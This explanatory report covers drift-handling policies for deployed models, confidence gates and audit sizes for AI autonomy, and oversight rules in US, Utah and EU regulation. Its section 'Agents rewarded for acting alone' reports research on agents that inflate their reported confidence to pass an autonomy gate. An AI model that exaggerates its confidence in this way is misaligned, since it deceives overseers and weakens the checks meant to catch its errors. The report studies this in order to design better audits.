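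The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The table gives each policy's average rank across the 13 streams (1 is best) when one retraining lowers the score as much as 1, 100 or 200 wrong predictions. It omits one policy that takes these penalties into account.

| Policy | Cost 1 | Cost 100 | Cost 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | 1.77 | 2.92 | 4.00 |
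| Retrain after an alarm | 2.15 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| Retrain after an alarm, with a trial release | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.69 |
| Graduated policy | 3.65 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| Never update | 4.46 | 3.77 | 3.54 |
| Alert only | 5.58 | 4.88 | 4.65 |

The prediction was wrong. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, the graduated policy did not come first on any stream with real changes. When it counted as much as 200, the differences between policies were no longer statistically significant. On four streams, the graduated policy beat never updating and both simple retraining policies over some range of these values, but the lowest of these ranges began at 41 wrong predictions per retraining.

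One reason was that outcomes arrived 800 cases late, and a full cycle of waiting, retraining and trial release took about 6,400 cases. The policy did comparatively well on a stream of insect sensor data whose changes were at least 25,000 cases apart, but badly where conditions changed continuously or before it could finish a cycle.

At low cost, removing the trial release from the graduated policy improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The trials had blocked many new models that would have been useful. Removing the trials also removed all rollbacks, which could happen only during a trial. The study therefore does not show what happens when an operator restores an old version long after a full release.

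The safeguards also gave no net benefit over simple retraining on corrupted data. In one test, the researchers changed the units of some flight data and deleted some values, in a way designed to escape the input check. The graduated policy cancelled trials after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. Out of 539,000 flights, it still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions, after costs, than simple retraining. Frequent retraining was valuable on this stream, and the graduated policy trained its models on fewer cases. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data, so the test could not show the harm that a model retrained on corrupted data does once the data are repaired.

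The policy did avoid unnecessary retraining. On a stream with no known drift, it never retrained, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times. On another stream, it retrained 60 times over 30 runs before the artificial change, while a policy of retraining after every alarm did so 510 times. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying real data also drifted.

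A follow-up supports the rule of resuming updates after 200 normal cases once corruption ends. The researchers placed a real change soon after a period of corrupted data. Under this rule, the policy was free to retrain when the change came, and its accuracy was 67.0%. With a fixed wait of 5,000 cases, the policy was still blocked from retraining when the change came in all 30 runs, and its accuracy was 62.5%. The researchers designed this stream to show the effect after finding none on the stream they had originally planned.

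### Planned updates under US medical-device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review a change to a medical device before the company releases the change. For many devices, whether it must do so depends on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to review planned changes in advance. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its submission for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

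FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changing a device that uses AI include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Simpler updates are the easiest to describe in such a plan. A company might propose a new intercept once a year, state how many outcomes each update requires, limit the size of the correction and name the test that each update must pass. It could also specify retraining on new data with the same inputs. An unforeseen change, such as adding a treatment that appears two years later, would probably fall outside the plan and might need its own review.

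### How the assumed costs affect the results

The original plan for *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* covered only retraining costs equal to 0.1 to 5 wrong predictions. At those costs, retraining is almost free, so frequent retraining is almost bound to win. If validation takes $30,000 of staff time and a wrong prediction costs $500, one retraining costs as much as 60 wrong predictions. At that cost, the graduated policy would beat the simple alternatives on one of the 13 streams.

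The policy that weighs retraining against the errors it could prevent counts each retraining as equivalent to a set number of errors. It retrains if the drop in accuracy multiplied by the expected number of cases until the next change is at least that number. For example, if accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points and the next change is expected in 4,000 cases, retraining could prevent 200 errors. When each retraining counted as up to 10 errors, this policy beat the graduated policy on 10 of the 13 streams. When each counted as 1,000 errors, it won on seven and lost on five.

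These calculations give all wrong predictions equal weight and count a prediction as wrong only when the model chooses the wrong class. If a model predicts an event only above 0.50, forecasting 0.15 for a true risk of 0.25 does not affect the result, because both values lead to the prediction "no event". But doctors who treat patients above a risk of 0.20 would wrongly leave this patient untreated. A hospital deciding whether an update is worth its price should therefore measure the loss in net benefit at its own treatment threshold.

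## Evidence on when a system should stop acting alone

Besides updating a model, an organisation can change which cases the model decides without a person. It usually does this with a gate, which lets the system act alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The operator often promises a minimum accuracy, such as 95%, on the cases the system decides alone.

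A gate makes two kinds of mistake. The system may take a wrong action that nobody checks, or a person may spend time on a case that the system would have got right. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that if confidence is calibrated, the cheapest threshold is

1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action).

If a wrong action costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95.

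Requiring a confidence of at least 0.95 in each case a system decides alone is stricter than requiring 95% accuracy across those cases. Suppose half of all cases have a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and half have 0.93. A system that decides all of them alone is right 96% of the time, which meets the accuracy requirement. But if one error is as bad as 20 human reviews, each case decided at 0.93 has an expected loss of 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 reviews, so it is better to send those cases to a person, which takes one review each.

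### Recalibration can withdraw autonomy

Recalibrating the forecasts reduces the system's autonomy even if the hospital keeps the gate at 0.95. The logistic map with a = 0 and b = 0.63, which turned a forecast of 0.90 into 0.80 in an earlier example, turns 0.97 into 0.90, so a case that used to pass now goes to a person. Only cases with an original confidence above about 0.991 still pass.

If the threshold comes from costs, this is the right result, because the system was wrong in 10% of such cases all along. If the operator instead chose the threshold by counting correct decisions in a labelled sample, they have to apply the same map to the threshold. The old threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and the same cases pass as before. When Brom chose thresholds by counting, recalibrating the confidence values first made almost no difference. In one test, the system decided 883 of 1,000 cases alone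 with recalibration and 882 without.

Recalibration can also let a system act alone in more cases. If a model was underconfident and a correction raises a forecast from 0.90 to 0.97, past the threshold for acting alone, the system starts to decide cases that people used to decide. Before releasing a correction, an operator should count how many cases would cross the threshold in each direction.

### How many decisions to audit

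To check a promise of at least 95% accuracy, the operator draws a random sample of the decisions that the system made alone and asks an expert to establish the right answers. If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of finding no error in n decisions would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. An audit of 59 decisions that finds no error therefore gives 95% confidence that the accuracy is at least 95%.

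If the plan allows one error, n has to satisfy

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 93 decisions. The table also shows how often a system that deserves to pass would do so.

| Errors allowed | Decisions to audit | Chance of passing if accuracy is 98% | Chance of passing if accuracy is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% |

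The smallest audit takes little work, but it fails most systems with an accuracy of 98%. The operator also has to decide before the audit how many errors to allow. If the operator plans to check 59 decisions, finds an error and then extends the audit to 93, a system with an accuracy of exactly 95% gets two chances to pass. The risk of passing it rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

Promising higher accuracy requires a much larger audit. A promise of 99% requires 299 decisions with no error, or 473 with one error. Brom's Bayesian version of the calculation gives nearly the same minimums of 58 decisions for 95% and 298 for 99%.

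### Thresholds chosen from a single estimate

Brom's audit (October 2026) examined typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. Software can use them, for example, to send a customer's message to the right department. The audit compared Jev 1.13, a commercial model, with several versions of Laya, an open model, mainly on short requests to a digital assistant.

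The simplest way to set a gate is to take a labelled sample and choose the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches the target. The observed accuracy at that threshold only just meets the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

A safer method, Learn then Test, starts at a strict threshold and lowers it step by step until a threshold fails. It tests each threshold with the same arithmetic as the audit above, so a threshold passes with 59 accepted cases and no errors, or 93 accepted cases and one error.

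Brom compared the methods in 190 evaluations. Each evaluation treated a fixed set of cases as the whole population, drew thousands of labelled samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample and checked the resulting accuracy on the whole set. A method failed an evaluation if it missed the accuracy target for clearly more than 5% of the samples. The simple rule failed 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed none.

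| Model | Evaluations | Promise kept, simple rule | Promise kept, Learn then Test | Decided alone per 1,000, simple rule | Decided alone per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 82 | 5 | 82 | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32 | 90 | 737 | 652 |

The guarantee reduces how much a system can decide alone, especially when the model is weak. With only 250 labelled cases and a target of 99%, Learn then Test let the systems decide nothing alone, because so few cases cannot guarantee that target. The simple rule still produced thresholds, which missed the target at least half of the time.

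Learn then Test's guarantee holds only for cases from the same population as the labelled sample. Brom also tried the gates on about 3,000 further requests per language from the same dataset. The fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original Portuguese requests to 96.5% on the new ones. This drop caused 30% of the thresholds that Learn then Test had chosen to miss a promise of 99%.

### A promise in another language

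The dataset contains the same requests in 52 locales (languages or regional versions of them). Brom set Jev's threshold on American English requests, with a promise of 95%, and applied the same threshold to the other 51 locales. The promise held in eight of them.

Jev was right in 96.2% of the English cases it decided alone, 1.2 percentage points above the promised 95%. Accuracy met the promised level in every locale where it fell by at most 1.1 points, and in no others. The threshold offered little protection because it let through more than 99% of the English requests.

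A monitor based on ECE would have missed the problem. Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, compared with 0.016 in English. Its confidence was still roughly right on average, but the old threshold now let through too many lower-confidence cases.

Setting new thresholds for each language helped in Brom's tests of Laya. The released version met the guarantee in only one locale with an English threshold, and in 35 with local thresholds from Learn then Test. With the local thresholds, however, it decided only 45 of 1,000 requests alone in the median locale.

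Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. With thresholds set on clean text, Jev missed the promised 95% in nine of 12 tests with noisy text, and the fine-tuned Laya missed it in 11. Typing errors could change even decisions made with high confidence. Brom searched for errors that would change the fine-tuned Laya's decisions, and the decisions that changed had a median confidence of 0.9999 beforehand.

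### Gates under drift

Brom then simulated a deployed gate with a promise of 95% on streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one kind of stream, requests on new topics appeared, and in another, two pairs of labels swapped meanings (a concept shift). The system received the right answers for all cases sent to people and for a random 5% of the cases it decided alone.

The main candidate was a Bayesian loop that retrained the model once the audited cases showed a high probability that accuracy had fallen below the promised level. The table compares it with other responses. The first two result columns give the share of 500-request windows after the change in which accuracy was below 95%. Cost is per request, counting 1 for each review or audit and 10 for each wrong action.

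| Response | Below 95%, new topics | Below 95%, swapped labels | Cost, new topics | Cost, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bayesian retraining loop | 86% | 93% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Recalibrate only | 57% | 38% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| New threshold in every window | 37% | 21% | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The loop reacted late. Its first retraining came a median of 1,924 requests after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels swapped. It had only about 25 audited decisions per window and required a 99% probability that the promise was broken. If accuracy falls to 90%, an ordinary 5% test on 25 decisions detects the fall only about a quarter of the time.

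Choosing a new threshold in every window with Learn then Test met the guarantee more often than any form of retraining. This method partly withdraws the system's autonomy, because the threshold rises when recent accuracy falls, and people decide everything if no threshold passes. It also took much more human work. After the labels swapped, people had to answer 572 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 133 under the retraining loop.

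On this scale, where lower is better, sending every request to a person would score 1 if reviewers made no mistakes. Leaving the model unchanged when new topics arrived scored 0.92, so most of the benefit of automation was lost. Even the best response violated the guarantee in more than a third of the windows on those streams, and Brom concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model after such a change.

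When the language switched from Portuguese to English without hurting accuracy, the loop met the guarantee in every window without needless retraining. It needed 94 fewer answers per 1,000 requests than setting a new threshold in every window.

Brom preregistered the claim about the loop's usefulness, and the results did not support it. The finding in favour of new thresholds is exploratory. That method ranked last in the preliminary runs, which used shorter streams, so its advantage needs confirmation on other data.

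### Random audits of automated decisions

Without audits, an operator learns the right answer mainly in cases where a person stepped in. Suppose a system decides 800 of 1,000 cases alone with 98% accuracy, and would be right in 70% of the 200 it sends to people. If its accuracy on the 800 falls to 90%, it takes 64 more wrong actions, but the 200 reviewed cases look the same as before. An audit of 5% of the automated cases, or 40 decisions, would find about four errors, compared with about one before the drop.

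The audit has to include decisions with very high confidence. Jev answered 819 Portuguese requests with a confidence of at least 0.97, and Brom found six errors among them. It also helps if auditors answer before they see the system's answer, since otherwise they may just agree with it.

Some outcomes occur only after one of the possible actions. If a bank's system rejects a loan application without human review, nobody learns whether the customer would have repaid the loan. A loan officer who audits the rejection can give only a second opinion. To observe whether such customers repay, the bank would have to approve a small random share of the applications that the system rejects.

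Human corrections can also hide a system's weakness. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives an example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors. The finished work is 90% correct, which makes the system look 35% more competent than it is. Azevedo proposes using only the system's answers before correction to decide how much autonomy it gets. The proposal is based on theory and simulations, but it needs no special data, since an organisation can store the system's first answer alongside the corrected one.

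### Agents rewarded for acting alone

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents whose training rewards both accurate confidence and completing tasks without approval. Such an agent might gain from passing a gate that controls when it can act alone, whereas a model trained only to forecast outcomes gains nothing from passing one.

Suppose an agent may act alone only if it reports at least a 0.95 chance of success, and its true chance is 0.90. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.90 raises its expected Brier penalty by (0.95 − 0.90)² = 0.0025, so exaggerating benefits the agent whenever permission to act alone is worth more than 0.0025 on the same scale. With a true chance of 0.70, permission would have to be worth more than 0.0625. Training would therefore favour exaggeration most strongly when the true chance is just below the threshold, because the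 added penalty is smallest there.

Lovén and colleagues prove that if an agent can't do some tasks reliably, no policy can be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once. Their experiment on 540 configurations supported all five of their hypotheses, and the results held on two more families of open models. These results show that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, but not how strong it is in commercial agents.

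Audits can reveal exaggerated confidence, but small exaggerations take many cases to detect. If decisions reported with 0.95 confidence are right only 90% of the time, an audit needs about 150 of them to detect the difference with 80% power. If they are right 92.5% of the time, it needs about 540.

### Criteria for withdrawing autonomy

The criteria below are proposals based on cost calculations and experiments with stored data. No trial described here has compared organisations that used different rules for withdrawing a system's autonomy.

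The clearest reason to stop a system from acting alone on any case is that its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, because raising the confidence threshold then doesn't help. In Brom's tests on political claims, where the models chose one of six truth ratings, Jev was right in only nine of its 20 most confident answers. No threshold could support a 90% accuracy target, so people would have to decide every case. However, a system whose confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers can still meet a 95% target if it is right 97% of the time overall. The operator therefore has to check accuracy as well as ranking (AUROC), and can limit the withdrawal to the kinds of case where both are poor.

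Temporarily stopping a system from acting alone is justified when the cause of a change is unknown. In the earlier example of a hospital with two possible explanations for the same inputs, patients with a forecast of 0.10 had a true risk of either 0.10 or 0.26. If the system sends home everyone with a forecast below 0.20, its decision is either right for all of these patients or wrong for all of them. Doctors could decide these cases until a random sample of outcomes shows which explanation is correct. If the cause is known, a narrower response is often enough. For example, when one laboratory has changed its units, only its patients need a doctor's decision while engineers repair the fault.

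A system can do more harm before anyone notices when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions a day alone, outcomes take 30 days, and the error rate rises from 3% to 10%. The system will make about 210 extra errors before the first outcomes from this period arrive. If doctors audit five decisions a day, after 12 days they will have checked 60 and found about six errors, instead of the usual two. Stopping the system then would limit the extra errors to about 84. A system with slow outcomes should therefore have quick expert audits or a stricter gate from the start.

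The cost formula gives a higher threshold for actions that could cause irreversible harm. If a wrong action costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.999. To be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 99.9%, an operator would have to audit 2,995 decisions without finding an error. For many such actions, it is more practical to have a person approve each one or to delay it long enough for someone to cancel it.

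### False alarms and human errors

Withdrawal also takes up reviewers' time, and the alarm that prompts it may be false. Suppose people take over 100 decisions a day for two weeks while engineers investigate, which takes 1,400 reviews. If the alarm is real, the system makes seven more errors per 100 cases than the reviewers, so withdrawal prevents 98 errors. If it is false, the system and the reviewers make equally many errors, so withdrawal prevents none. If preventing one error is worth 20 reviews, preventing 98 is worth 1,960, and withdrawal is justified only if the alarm has at least a 71% chance of being real. If preventing one error is worth 200 reviews, a 7% chance is enough. Weak evidence can therefore justify withdrawal when errors are very harmful, but not when they are minor.

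Brom's cost formula gives each review a fixed cost and does not treat reviewers' errors separately. If people are wrong in a share h of the cases they receive, the cheapest threshold becomes

1 − h − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action).

With h = 0.04 and a wrong action counted as equal to 20 reviews, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.91. The value of h should be the human error rate on cases near the threshold, which may be harder than average. That error rate can also rise when a withdrawal suddenly gives reviewers several times as much work. In 2020, a hospital paused its sepsis alerts because of complaints from nurses, who already had more alerts than they could handle.

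An audit should not count every disagreement between a person and a system as the system's error, because the person may be wrong. Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions, compared its system with clinicians on 500 telehealth visits. Its proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) reports that the main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, and that experts judged the AI's performance better in 36% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. These figures come from the company's own study.

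### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah allows companies to test medical AI under temporary exemptions from its licensing rules. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10%.

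The accounts differ on the last stage. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) and *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* (KDXU) both describe a weekly sample. The KDXU article adds that the AI refers a patient to a physician when its confidence is low, so the pilot also uses a gate.

These accounts describe how review loosens, but none mentions a rule for tightening it again if the AI gets worse. The contract for Doctronic's earlier pilot has no such rule either. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then check 5% to 10% each month. The contract lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no pass marks. The state could restore full review, since it can end the agreement at any time or amend the safety plan in writing, but the contract doesn't require it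 to do so after any particular result.

In another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set pass marks, requiring more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. These are limits on a single estimate, like the simple rule in Brom's audit. A system whose true agreement rate is exactly 98% would pass the first stage about 44% of the time. A system with four disagreements in 250 requests, the most the rule allows, could have a true rate as low as 96.4%.

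The last stage may also react slowly. If a company issues 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 20 of them, and collecting 59 checks takes three months. The company could tighten oversight by, for example, returning to advance review after three disagreements in any month's 20 checks. At a disagreement rate of 2%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months, and at 10%, in about a third of them.

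Utah has already used judgement to reduce the autonomy of Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI. The state's medical licensing board demanded an immediate suspension of the pilot in April 2026, but regulators refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Medical Economics, 2026). HealthDay reports that the state kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. The state's data for the first five months show that the AI passed 28% of requests to a clinician, but not how accurate it was on the rest.

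The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, addresses human error by expecting companies to publish how often their AI disagrees with reviewers and how often human reviewers disagree with each other. The second rate helps readers interpret claims such as Nolla's, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests. If two doctors also agree 96% of the time, the AI agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, but if they agree 99% of the time, the AI may disagree with them up to four times as often as they disagree with each other.

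### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72). High-risk systems include credit scoring and many medical devices. If the provider has reason to think that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must immediately bring the system into compliance or withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate (Article 20).

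Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to believe that its use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

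The Act doesn't specify a calibration error, an audit size or an accuracy at which a system must stop acting alone. Providers therefore have to set these limits in their own monitoring plans, and hospitals and banks need to know those limits to recognise when they have reason to suspend a system.
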